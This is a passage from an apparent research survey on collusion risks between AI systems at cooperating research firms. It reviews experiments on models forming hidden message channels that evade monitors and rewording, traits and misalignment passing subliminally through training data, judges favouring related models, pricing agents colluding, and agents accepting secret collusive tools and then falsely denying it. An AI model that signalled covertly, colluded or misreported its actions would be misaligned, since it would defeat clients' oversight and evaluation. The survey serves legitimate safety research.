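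These figures are only weak evidence that using different developers prevents hidden communication. Luna comes from the same developer as the receiver and did no better than chance. Sonnet scored so low mainly because the monitor rejected nearly all of its final messages, which counted as failures. Opus established a channel in three games out of ten. When the sender only had to choose among fixed summaries, with no monitor, Sol identified the secret value from Sonnet's choices 65% of the time in one set of 30 games. With the roles reversed, accuracy stayed at chance. Capability, the monitor and which model sends or receives all seem to affect the results, and nobody has yet varied the developer while holding those constant.

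Models can also share expectations before they interact. Dineen and colleagues separately asked copies of Sol to match four values with four sentences about the weather, this time with permission to signal. Senders and receivers almost always chose the same order, from clear skies to thunderstorms, so a new receiver could read the code at once. When the sentences were about an inspection and had a less obvious order, a new receiver initially did no better than chance. Models from different developers might share the more obvious orderings, since people use them widely, but the researchers tested this only with Sol.

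### Whether models would choose to do it

Most of these experiments measured models' ability to exchange hidden messages. In the study by Dimgba and Williams, a program did the encoding, so the models made no choice. Rippin and colleagues told their agents to build or plan a channel. These results are little evidence of how often an AI research service would start signalling on its own.

The experiments by Dineen and colleagues come closer to measuring a tendency to signal, because nobody asked the senders to signal and the instructions told them not to disclose the secret. But the scoring rewarded disclosure, since both agents gained only when the receiver found the right answer, which it could not do reliably without the secret. Accuracy also does not show whether a sender meant to break the rule or drifted towards wording that had scored well before. The leak is the same for the client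 either way, but an instruction is more likely to stop a deliberate breach than an unnoticed drift.

Results varied widely with the set-up. In early versions of the experiment, all seven pairs of Sol agents formed a channel when the instructions permitted signalling. In a separate study, where the sender had to keep the value confidential, only two of twenty pairs did. The studies also differed in their public reports, monitors and feedback, so the instruction may explain only part of the gap. Agents in the later security task succeeded ten times out of ten, which shows that an instruction alone is not dependable.

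In the five-supplier project, a fee that every supplier receives on release would resemble the shared score in these games. None of these studies tested opposed rewards, such as a fee for each confirmed fault.

### Detection and rewording

An observer can use a detector to look for hidden messages, or reword everything to try to destroy them. Dimgba and Williams compared these defences using text from two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The receiver already knew the code, and every message was readable before the defence was applied. They set the detector either to catch more messages or to raise very few false alarms. The table gives results out of 104 texts of each kind.

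| Defence | Dense messages stopped | Sparse messages stopped | Clean texts altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword everything | 104 | 103 | 104 |
| Reword what a sensitive detector flags | 104 | 72 | 35 |
| Reword what a cautious detector flags | 51 | 1 | 1 |

Rewording worked almost perfectly when applied to every text, but deciding which texts to reword was less reliable. The cautious detector flagged one sparse message in 104 and one clean text in 104, so an alarm gave no evidence of a sparse message. It caught about 49% of dense messages, but if only one report in a thousand contained such a message, roughly 19 alarms in 20 would still be false. When a simulated attacker could change channels after a failure, complete deliveries against the sensitive setting rose from 6 to 12 out of 48, but the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

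Rewording is less effective against agents that can learn. Dineen and colleagues had a separate copy of Sol reword the final updates in the ten Sol games, and the receiver's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 45%, still well above chance. In three new games, they reworded every update from the first exchange. By the end, the receivers were right 75%, 87.5% and 87.5% of the time, against 100% in matched games without rewording. The agents had learned to communicate despite the rewording, although it slowed them down.

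Rewording also damaged the legitimate content. In 45 of the 160 reworded final updates, logs originally described as available or awaiting review were described as under active review. A client that reworded safety reports in this way would introduce errors. Motwani and colleagues identified a more basic limit. Even perfect rewording cannot prevent collusion through open, truthful messages, because the sender can still choose which true things to report.

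Cachin's measure is also hard to apply in practice, because it compares suspicious text with ordinary text. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has a sample of language model reasoning known to be free of hidden messages, since collecting one would first require a way to detect such messages. The paper instead proposes that an auditor give the text to the suspected receiver and to a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code, then measure how much the text improves each one's performance on a task. A larger improvement for the receiver is evidence of a hidden message.

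In one test, a model trained to reason in code words benefited greatly from its own notes, while a model trained on the same task without the code words benefited only about 8% as much. Similarly, in the experiments with Sol, the final updates raised the experienced receiver's accuracy by about 71 percentage points compared with a standard reply, but left an inexperienced receiver's accuracy near chance.

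Separate firms would find it hard to meet the method's conditions. The auditor must be able to replay the text to the receiver, observe the response safely, and see an effect during the test. In the five-supplier project, the client would need the evaluation supplier's permission to run its system with its memory intact, and would miss a message that the system acted on weeks later. When Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write in a cipher, ordinary GPT-4.1 read the result somewhat better than the newer GPT-5 did, perhaps because the two versions of GPT-4.1 had similar habits. If so, a related model may be better at both auditing and colluding.

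Ghanem deals directly with agents that serve different organisations, none of which can inspect the others' models or private instructions. The proposed detector looks for patterns in messages, timing and the use of tools. Its performance is unknown because the results in the August 2026 paper are placeholders for real measurements. The limit on detection does not depend on those results. It falls to α + √(ρε/2) if an observer sees only a fraction ρ of the colluders' messages and each message contributes separately to detectability. In the earlier example of 50 reports, a firm that saw only a quarter of them could detect the habit at most 36% of the time, compared with 72% if it saw them all.

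### What could pass between research firms

Firms that divide AI research between them exchange code, datasets, papers and model outputs, but their AI systems usually have no agreed way to hide messages in these files. The experiments suggest that a first attempt at secret communication would therefore be unreliable, especially if it had to withstand close inspection. A one-bit message is the exception, because there are only two ways to assign two signals to two meanings, so two systems that each chose at random would match half the time. But the receiver would also have to know that a message existed and which feature of the file carried it.

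Repeated work weakens this protection. The Sol agents needed only one bit of feedback per round, and the data system could get the same from a client that accepts or rejects each file. Limiting feedback seems to be a good way to intervene. In one comparison, pairs with eight rounds of experience rose from 54% accuracy to 88% when feedback continued, but reached only 58% when it stopped. A client could report acceptance in large batches, though this would also slow honest improvement.

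Restarting systems between tasks should also help, provided the new copies cannot read the old exchanges. Eight recent rounds were enough for an experienced Sol receiver to identify 95.6% of the findings, so a short project log might restore most of a code. Changing partners would probably disrupt communication too. In one set of games, a Sol receiver reading Sonnet's messages was right only 33% of the time when researchers gave it the history of a different game. Changing partners would lose this benefit if the new partner ran the same model and could read the same log.

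A client's ability to remove hidden messages also depends on the type of file. It can reword a supplier's covering note without much harm, but it cannot freely rewrite a dataset or a program. It can replace free text with fixed fields, which according to Ghanem leaves less room for hidden signals, but an evaluation report must still contain at least one bit to give the verdict. Published papers and public code reach many firms at once and could give their systems a common set of schemes to choose from, although a paper's author gets little feedback about what any particular reader did with it. The main experiments here used short pieces of prose, so their success rates may not apply to datasets or large programs. Traits can also pass to a new model through its training data, but that is a separate problem because it works without a shared code.

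Long projects are also the least tested case. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions. The best evidence of such a pattern would be a complete record of what the sender knew, what it wrote and what the receiver did next. In one set of games between Sonnet and Sol, a simple program that used only the receiver's record of past successes could read 61% of the final messages, close to the receiver's own 65%. When the systems belong to different firms, the sender's firm holds the secret and the receiver's firm holds the history needed to interpret the wording, so an investigator would need both firms to cooperate.

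## Experiments on models that share training origins

Models with common origins can influence or resemble one another without the shared code that hidden messages need. Traits can pass from one model to another through ordinary training data, and models that learned from the same material tend to make the same mistakes. A model's training lineage is the base model, data and teacher models it descends from, and two models share lineage when these overlap.

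### How systems at different firms become related

Two firms' systems share lineage most directly when both firms adapt the same base model. The data supplier and the evaluation supplier could do this without either knowing that the other had. A firm may also train its model on another model's answers. This is called distillation, and developers often do it for efficiency, according to Scientific American. The five-supplier project uses distillation by design, since the new model learns from examples that the data supplier's system wrote. Firms that avoid both routes still pretrain on much of the same public text. Models now also help to filter that text, as Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*.

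Suppose the new model deletes files without permission and the evaluation system passes it anyway. The evaluation system may have missed the fault because its training neglected the same cases as the data system's training, which would be a correlated error and requires no intent. Or it may have noticed the fault and rated it harmless because both systems learned to tolerate unauthorised changes to files, which would be a shared disposition. It is collusion only if the evaluation system passes the model as its part of a joint effort. A client could look for collusion by varying what the evaluation system can expect from its partner while leaving the file unchanged. An evaluator that overlooks or excuses the fault should give the same verdict either way, but a colluding one may not.

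### How a trait passes through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data unrelated to that trait. *Nature* published the work in 2026. To run the basic experiment, Feng and colleagues instructed a language model, the teacher, to love cats and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They threw out any answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. They then trained a student, a fresh copy of the same base model, on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction. Finally, they asked the student, in many different wordings, to name its favourite animal.

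The result depended on the training method. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose capacity depends on its "rank". After training on about 25,800 lists, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat 87% of the time. When the researchers instead retrained all of the student's parameters on the same lists, it named the cat 3% of the time.

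Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a student and a teacher model that start with the same parameters. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises it as showing that, under suitable conditions, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher.

A simplified case shows why. Let Δ be the small parameter change that gave the teacher its trait. On an input x, this changes the teacher's output by about J(x)Δ, where the matrix J(x) describes how the output responds to each parameter. Suppose a student with the same base model takes one small training step, of size η, to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. Its parameters move by ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ. The dot product of this movement with Δ is η‖J(x)Δ‖², which is never negative. The step therefore moves the student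 partly towards the teacher or leaves it where it was, whether x concerns animals or numbers. A student built on a different base model has a different matrix, K(x), and the two base models' outputs differ by an amount d(x) that is unrelated to the trait. This student's step is ηK(x)ᵀ(d(x) + J(x)Δ), which isn't guaranteed to give it the trait. The argument covers only small steps and doesn't estimate how much of the trait the student acquires.

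Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced the process inside the models. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) in a fairly constant direction. Training on the teacher's lists shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When the researchers cancelled the shift in the teacher while it wrote its lists, students picked up almost none of the trait. Cancelling it in a trained student removed more than half of the behaviour.

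The same work suggests why the effect is mostly specific to one model. Adding a trait's direction to a model generally made it better at predicting lists that a copy of itself had written with that trait. But directions found in a model called OLMo made it worse at predicting lists from Alibaba's Qwen. The two models apparently represent the same trait differently, so the traces the trait leaves in one model's lists have little effect on the other.

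### When the base models differ

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between different base models, for example from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same for a skill. They trained a Qwen model to count letters in text and collected its answers to unrelated instructions. Training another copy of Qwen on these answers raised its counting accuracy from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. Nemotron, which has a different base, reached only 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control trained on an ordinary Qwen model's answers. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

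Tang and colleagues found that some transfer occurs between different base models. They did thousands of training runs with Pythia and OLMo, two families of small research models. In each comparison, they counted the students that gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
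|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting parameters and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Some transfer remained after every change, but it usually shrank to a few percentage points. Exceptions included a gain of 61 points between Pythia models that shared neither starting parameters nor data order. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, and a commercial developer would probably notice that damage.

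Transfer was more consistent when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word instead of from finished text. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the teacher passed on more of the preference than a teacher made from the student's own base model did. Part of this signal came from the probabilities of animal names. When the researchers removed these in one such test, almost nothing passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. A data supplier that delivers only text does not hand over next-word probabilities, but a firm that uses an open-weight model as a teacher can read them directly.

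Preferences can also pass between model families through prose. Andrew Draganov and colleagues used a teacher model that favoured, for example, the United Kingdom. It answered everyday questions, and they filtered out answers that referred to the country. Students from other families still acquired the preference. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found subtle traces of the preference in the filtered text, which people and language models could often identify by reading it. The students may simply have learned from these weak hints. If so, the transfer would be easier to detect in prose than in the number lists, which contain nothing a reader could notice.

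On this evidence, choosing a data supplier with a different base model should give the client considerable but incomplete protection. Testing the data on a convenient small model first would help less than it seems to, because data that leaves that model unaffected might still affect the client's model. Tang and colleagues found that the ability to pass on a preference and the ability to acquire one develop separately, and that swapping teacher and student could change the result sharply.

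Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that subliminal learning is fragile. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt. One student, trained with a system prompt naming it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 0.9% with a prompt naming it Qwen.

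Their claim about LoRA has not held up. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the peak disappeared and transfer fell as rank rose. With far more data, students acquired the trait even when the researchers retrained every parameter, and Tang and colleagues saw the same in a small Pythia model. The correction does not affect the separate finding about dependence on instructions. That finding should not reassure the client much, because an evaluation supplier using a different prompt would miss a trait that appears only under the training prompt.

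### Traits that matter more than a favourite animal

Dubiński and colleagues used teachers and students with the same base model to test traits closer to those that worry safety researchers. They modified a Qwen model so that it cheated in a chess game it could not win honestly, for example by overwriting the board. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Another teacher replied in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students, which had seen neither names nor French in this training, replied in French to 23.5% of such prompts but to none with men's names, so a test that used only men's names would have missed the behaviour.

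In these two experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities. When they learned from plain number lists instead, the French habit took 4.5 million lists to transfer, compared with about 90,000 when they learned from probabilities, and it peaked at 17%. Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that such traits can transfer, but do not claim to know how often this happens in commercial training. More data may make transfer more likely. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, adding new examples strengthened the transfer while repeating old ones did not, and data suppliers provide new examples in bulk.

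Misaligned behaviour can transfer between models in a similar way. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) kept the same misaligned teacher and varied which model wrote the training text. Students became misaligned most often when the text came from a model in the teacher's own family, but transfer was still substantial when it came from another family. However, the researchers had misaligned the other models that wrote text with the same data as the teacher, so they were not independent of it.

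Inspecting the data's content would not reliably stop any of this. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a copy of GPT-4.1 nano with a preference for dolphins faithfully paraphrased sentences that were hostile to dolphins, and a student model trained on the paraphrases still came to favour dolphins. Anthropic found in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. This matters when one firm buys training data from another, because screening the files may be the only check the buyer can make.

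A system can even pass on a trait without writing anything. Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues devised a method, which Feng and colleagues also tested, that selects examples from an existing dataset. Each example has a prompt p, a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻. With s as an instruction such as "You love owls" and π as the model's probability of giving an answer, the method scores the example by

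w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)].

A high score means the instruction makes the model lean further towards the preferred answer. Students trained on only the high-scoring examples can acquire the trait, and Tang and colleagues note that this works across model families. In the five-supplier project, the data system both writes and filters examples. Its filtering could shape the new model even if people had written all the examples.

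The client may do better by controlling the training or examining the finished model. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that keeps the student's outputs close to the base model's, especially early in training. In models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the method greatly reduced the transfer and preserved much of the intended learning. But Feng and colleagues found that several other standard ways of restraining training made the transfer stronger.

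*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to identify an acquired trait from the parameters of a single trained model, and it worked for nearly every student tested. The client owns the new model, so it could use a similar method without any supplier's cooperation. The client might have to look for more than the teacher's trait, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students also pick up related traits, sometimes more strongly than the one the teacher had.

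All of these experiments concern shared dispositions rather than collusion. The researchers created the traits, nobody asked the teachers to pass them on, and the students did not choose what they learned. A data system that understood the effect could use it deliberately, for instance to make the client's new model inclined to trust the data system. This would be most likely to work if the data system and the new model shared a base model. The data system would also need to find out whether the new model had acquired the trait, perhaps from the evaluation system's reports.

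### Models that make the same mistakes

Models can make correlated errors even if neither taught the other. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how far models' mistakes overlap. Its measure, CAPA, corrects for the fact that two models that are both usually right will usually agree.

For a multiple-choice question, let p₁(o) and p₂(o) be the probabilities that two models give to option o. Their observed agreement, A, is the sum of p₁(o)p₂(o) over all options, averaged over the questions. The agreement expected of independent models is E = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)m, where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and m is the average of 1/(number of options − 1). The last term of E is the probability that both choose the same wrong option. CAPA is (A − E)/(1 − E). It is zero when the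 models agree only as much as independent models would, and higher when their mistakes overlap more.

In an invented example, two models each give the correct option a probability of 80% on four-option questions. Their expected agreement, E, is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 0.653. If their observed agreement is 0.80, CAPA is 0.147/0.347, or about 0.42.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two sets of exam-style questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Comparing only models from different developers removes much of the influence of direct descent, but not all, since one developer can train on another's outputs. *Correlated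 Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that errors were more alike among accurate models, and among those with the same developer or base architecture.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three rival companies, on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77, whereas the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

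If n equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts is as accurate as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters and twenty to about 1.3, so adding more AI evaluators would be nearly useless, just as copies add nothing to the earlier calculation about defectors. At a human correlation of 0.2, twenty forecasters are equivalent to about 4.2 independent ones. But 0.77 probably overstates how similar the models are, because an unexpected event pushes any sensible forecaster's error in the same direction. The human range also comes from earlier research, so the two figures may not be comparable.

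A client wants to know whether its evaluators would miss the same dangerous behaviour, and exam questions and forecasts are only rough guides to that. The client could measure it more directly by planting known faults in a test model, sending that model to several candidate evaluators and choosing those whose misses overlap least. This would be easier than investigating the candidates' lineage, which suppliers may keep secret, and it would also pick up similarities unrelated to lineage. The test would reveal correlated errors and some shared dispositions, but not how the evaluators would behave if they had something to gain by keeping quiet.

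Goel and colleagues also trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones. The stronger models improved more on tasks where the two made different mistakes (the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85). Even apart from the risk of collusion, a client therefore has a reason to buy its training data from a supplier whose system differs from its own.

### Judges that favour familiar work

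If evaluators are more lenient towards models that resemble them, shared lineage is a problem even without any intent to collude. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-form answers from 39 models, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that reflects accuracy, because capable judges resemble capable models. With accuracy held constant, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% for a larger model from Meta's Llama family. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model had scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

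Correlated errors alone could explain this result. A judge model that makes the same error as the model that wrote the answer will mark the wrong answer correct, even if it has no bias towards that model. Studies of self-preference, in which models judge their own answers, try to separate favouritism from shared errors and from real differences in quality.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how each judge ranked its own medical answer with how outside judges ranked it. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Hiding the authors' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges were responding mostly to the text. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. All the judges showed some self-preference, and models built on Qwen favoured one another in nine of twelve pairings.

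Other studies found that judges favoured their own model family much less. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used human ratings to control for quality and found no significant preference in any of three families. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges from Google's Gemma family and from Llama favoured their relatives by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work showing that simple comparisons can make better answers look like bias. Models' preference for their own answers therefore seems fairly well established, but their preference for relatives' answers is weaker and depends on the models and the task. That weaker preference would be a poor basis for collusion between suppliers, though even a few points could change a close release decision.

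Some of the bias may depend on judges recognising who wrote an output, which real collusion would also require. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asked judges to guess whether they had written each output. Self-preference was much stronger for outputs they recognised as their own, particularly on a coding test. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed stylistic clues by having models judge selections instead of prose. Self-preference was no longer significant after controlling for quality and each judge's severity, but labels naming the judge or another model as the source did produce a bias.

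That seems to conflict with the medical study, where names made little difference. Perhaps evaluators can already tell who wrote a piece of prose, so a name adds little, but they can't tell who made a bare list of selections. If so, the client should withhold suppliers' names and also have the systems report in fixed fields rather than prose. An evaluator could still recognise the new model itself from its answers to test questions.

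A judge can also favour its developer. Qureshi, summarising an interview with Owain Evans, a co-author of the original work on subliminal learning, describes a test in which users asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates if the user mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, its developer, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. The answers did not disclose the bias. If several suppliers rented the same model, their systems could all share a bias on any question that involved its developer's interests, and the client might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. This would be another shared disposition, since each system would have the bias even if it were the only one.

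If the evaluation system were cooperating deliberately, it would be more lenient towards the same file when it expected the data system to return the favour, or when it knew that a bad report would get a copy of itself retrained. These studies of judges did not vary what a judge could expect in return, and a judge gained nothing by overrating a related model's essay.

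## Experiments on groups of agents with a reason to collude

Several experiments have given AI agents a chance to cooperate and a way to gain at someone else's expense. Most use markets or games, where researchers can calculate how honest agents would play and measure how far the tested agents depart from that.

### Pricing agents that avoid price wars

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment with language models, which is now mainly of historical interest. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 sold competing products for 300 periods. In each period both agents set prices simultaneously, then saw both prices and their own sales and profit. They could not exchange messages, and nobody told them that the rival was an AI system. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

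The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. Both led to prices above the competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more by changing its own price alone. In one version, the sellers were told repeatedly that profit was the priority, and together they earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. In the other, they were told that a lower price usually sells more, and they set lower prices than in the first. An engineer could easily write either version without thinking about collusion.

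High prices do not prove collusion, because an agent may be bad at finding the best price. Fish and colleagues therefore tested whether the agents' written plans affected what they charged. They reran single periods after replacing an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. The agents reacted only mildly to each other. In the runs with higher prices, a seller cut its price by about 10 cents after its rival cut by a dollar. Fear of a price war seems to explain part of the high prices, but probably not all of them.

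The August 2026 version of the paper reports the same pattern with the much newer GPT-5.2. It also reports that a simple check failed. When asked whether it would lead a merchant into a cartel, ChatGPT answered that it would not, although GPT-4 had set collusive prices in the experiment.

### Differences that weaken price collusion

Separate firms would rarely run two identical agents with identical instructions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested which differences matter. The results are in a version from January 2026. Most of the sellers ran on a model with 32 billion parameters ("32B") from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The researchers told "patient" sellers to use a discount factor of 0.95 and "short-sighted" sellers to care only about the current period. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods, and a run ended early if the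 prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods.

| Sellers | Average price | Rise over the two-seller competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| Two short-sighted | $1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| One sees its rival's past prices, one does not | $1.58 | 7% |
| Patient 32B model and patient 14B model | $1.78 | 21% |
| Patient model and a fixed Q-learning program | $1.51 | 2% |
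| Patient model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient | $1.51 | 3% |

The result on hidden prices suggests that separation between organisations may make collusion harder, since firms hide much of their work from one another. In a typical run, the seller that could not see its rival's prices stayed at $1.60 and did not respond when the rival tried to raise prices. The rival then undercut it and settled at $1.55.

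Keppo and colleagues extend the repeated-game condition to cover this case. Let N be a seller's profit per period under competition, C its profit under collusion, D its profit in a period when it undercuts, and ρ the probability that its rival notices. Collusion can last if each seller's discount factor is at least

(D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N)).

The experiment's demand formula gives N = 0.223, C = 0.327 and D = 0.364 at a collusive price of $1.80, if the cheat undercuts as profitably as it can. The threshold is then about 0.26 if the rival always notices and 0.78 if it notices one time in ten. At 0.95, the sellers were patient enough in either case. The seller without price data could also have used its own sales as a clue, because such an undercut would reduce them by about 31%. So hiding the prices worked partly because this agent was poor at inferring them, and a more capable agent might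 do better.

The difference in model size slowed collusion without preventing it. The larger model set a high price early and the smaller one gradually followed, which took 458 periods on average, compared with 195 for the matched pair. This suggests that a gap in ability offers little protection. But both models were built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and distilled from the same DeepSeek model, and no market in the study mixed language models from different developers, so the effect of different origins remains unknown. The Q-learning programs were unrelated to the language models, but they work by keeping a table of how profitable each price has been, so they differ from a language model far more than two companies' language models differ from each other.

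The study understates how far larger groups raised prices because it compares every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Competition among more sellers would push prices lower. By the same demand formula, the competitive price for five sellers is about $1.31. Their average of $1.51 was about 15% above that, although their prices never settled. Three sellers reached $2.00, which is what a single owner of all three products would charge. Adding sellers did make collusion slower and less stable, as Drexler's first condition predicts, but the drop to 3% exaggerates the effect.

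Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs per condition. Two patient sellers charged 57% more than the competitive price. Pairing a patient seller with a short-sighted one reduced the markup to 36%, and hiding one seller's price data reduced it to 42%. Both reductions were proportionally smaller than in the DeepSeek model. The lower prices may have raised the sellers' profits, because joint profit peaks at a price of about $1.92 and the matched pair charged $2.31. At the two mismatched pairs' average prices of $2.00 and $2.09, each seller would earn about 0.33 and 0.32 per period, compared with 0.24 for the matched pair.

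A plain instruction to avoid collusion, with no explanation of how, had a much larger effect. The patient GPT-5-mini sellers cut their average price from $2.31 to $1.04, just above their cost of $1.00. At that price, each would earn about a tenth of the profit it would make under ordinary competition, so a firm would have a commercial reason to remove the instruction. An evaluation system that overreacted to such an instruction in the same way might reject honest work. The tests did not include a market in which only one seller had the instruction, which could easily happen when each supplier writes its own instructions.

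### Agents offered a secret advantage

Pricing agents can come to collude without deciding to. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) gave agents an explicit choice about whether to collude. They offered agents in four-player games either a private channel to one other player or a private strategic hint for the pair. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the others. An agent that accepted chose a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner also agreed. Agents could refuse without penalty.

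Ten of the twelve models tested accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The exceptions were Qwen2.5-72B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which always refused. But when a neutral description didn't mention that the tools were unfair, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hint 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90% of the time. An explicit ethical warning reduced acceptance to between 0% and 16% in the larger models that had accepted before. Wording matters here as much as it does in pricing, and somebody who wanted two systems to collude would choose the neutral description.

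The motive affected the behaviour of some models. When the researchers removed the instruction to maximise points and survival, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint fell from 100% to 14%, although it still always accepted the channel. The eight open-weight models did not change their behaviour.

This study did mix models from different developers. GPT-4.1 chose Claude as its partner in 97% of the hint offers it accepted. Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an active alliance. But each offer allowed only one invitation. In a longer project, an agent could ask another model after a refusal, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly everything. Claude's refusals also did not warn the other players.

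The researchers then let four small open-weight models play with the tools, using three random seeds. In one game, *Liar's Bar*, players lay cards face down and may lie about them, and only the next player can challenge the claim. This resembles the evaluation supplier's position, since a false claim succeeds if the only player who can check it stays silent. With the private channel, colluding players challenged 30.7% of the time instead of 97.6%, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points per game. About 74% of their private messages contained promises not to challenge each other. The pairs that gained included a model from the French developer Mistral with one from Meta, so the models did not need to come from the same developer. The hint told agents not to challenge their partner, whereas agents with the channel worked out that arrangement themselves.

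Newer models gave similar results in a separate test of the offers. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 each accepted a neutrally described channel in all 50 trials. When the offer described the channel as unfair, Opus 5 still always accepted it, Sonnet 5 never did, and the two OpenAI models accepted it 6% and 10% of the time. Sonnet 5 also refused the neutral offer whenever the prompt mentioned an outside evaluator, even one that could not see its decision, so a client who tested it openly would see only refusals.

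Zeng and Rudzicz also asked these four models whether they had accepted a tool. They put the question 456 times to agents that had accepted a collusive tool, varying whether the observer could check the record and whether agents lost points for admitting it. The agents falsely denied it 72 times, and in 65 of those cases they kept the tool. Opus 5 never denied it, while Sonnet 5 always denied it when the observer could see only its report. However, Sonnet 5 also often denied accepting harmless tools, so its denials may have little to do with hiding collusion. Denials almost disappeared when the observer could check the record. In a project split between firms, the client would need access to each supplier's records to get the same benefit.

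### Private channels in cooperative groups

Research suppliers are supposed to work together, unlike the players in those games, who were rivals from the start. The set-up in *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the suppliers' situation. Its agents share out software tasks, transfer hospital patients or schedule meetings, and are told to maximise the group's total reward. The researchers can calculate the reward that other choices would have earned, so they can detect collusion from the agents' actions as well as their messages.

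An agent's "regret" is the best reward it could have got, given what the others did, minus the reward it got. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the agents outside it minus the average regret of those inside. For example, if two colluding agents each fell 1 point short of their best result and the others each fell 3 points short, the coalition's advantage would be 2 points. As a second measure, a language model reads the messages and scores them for collusion from 0 to 5.

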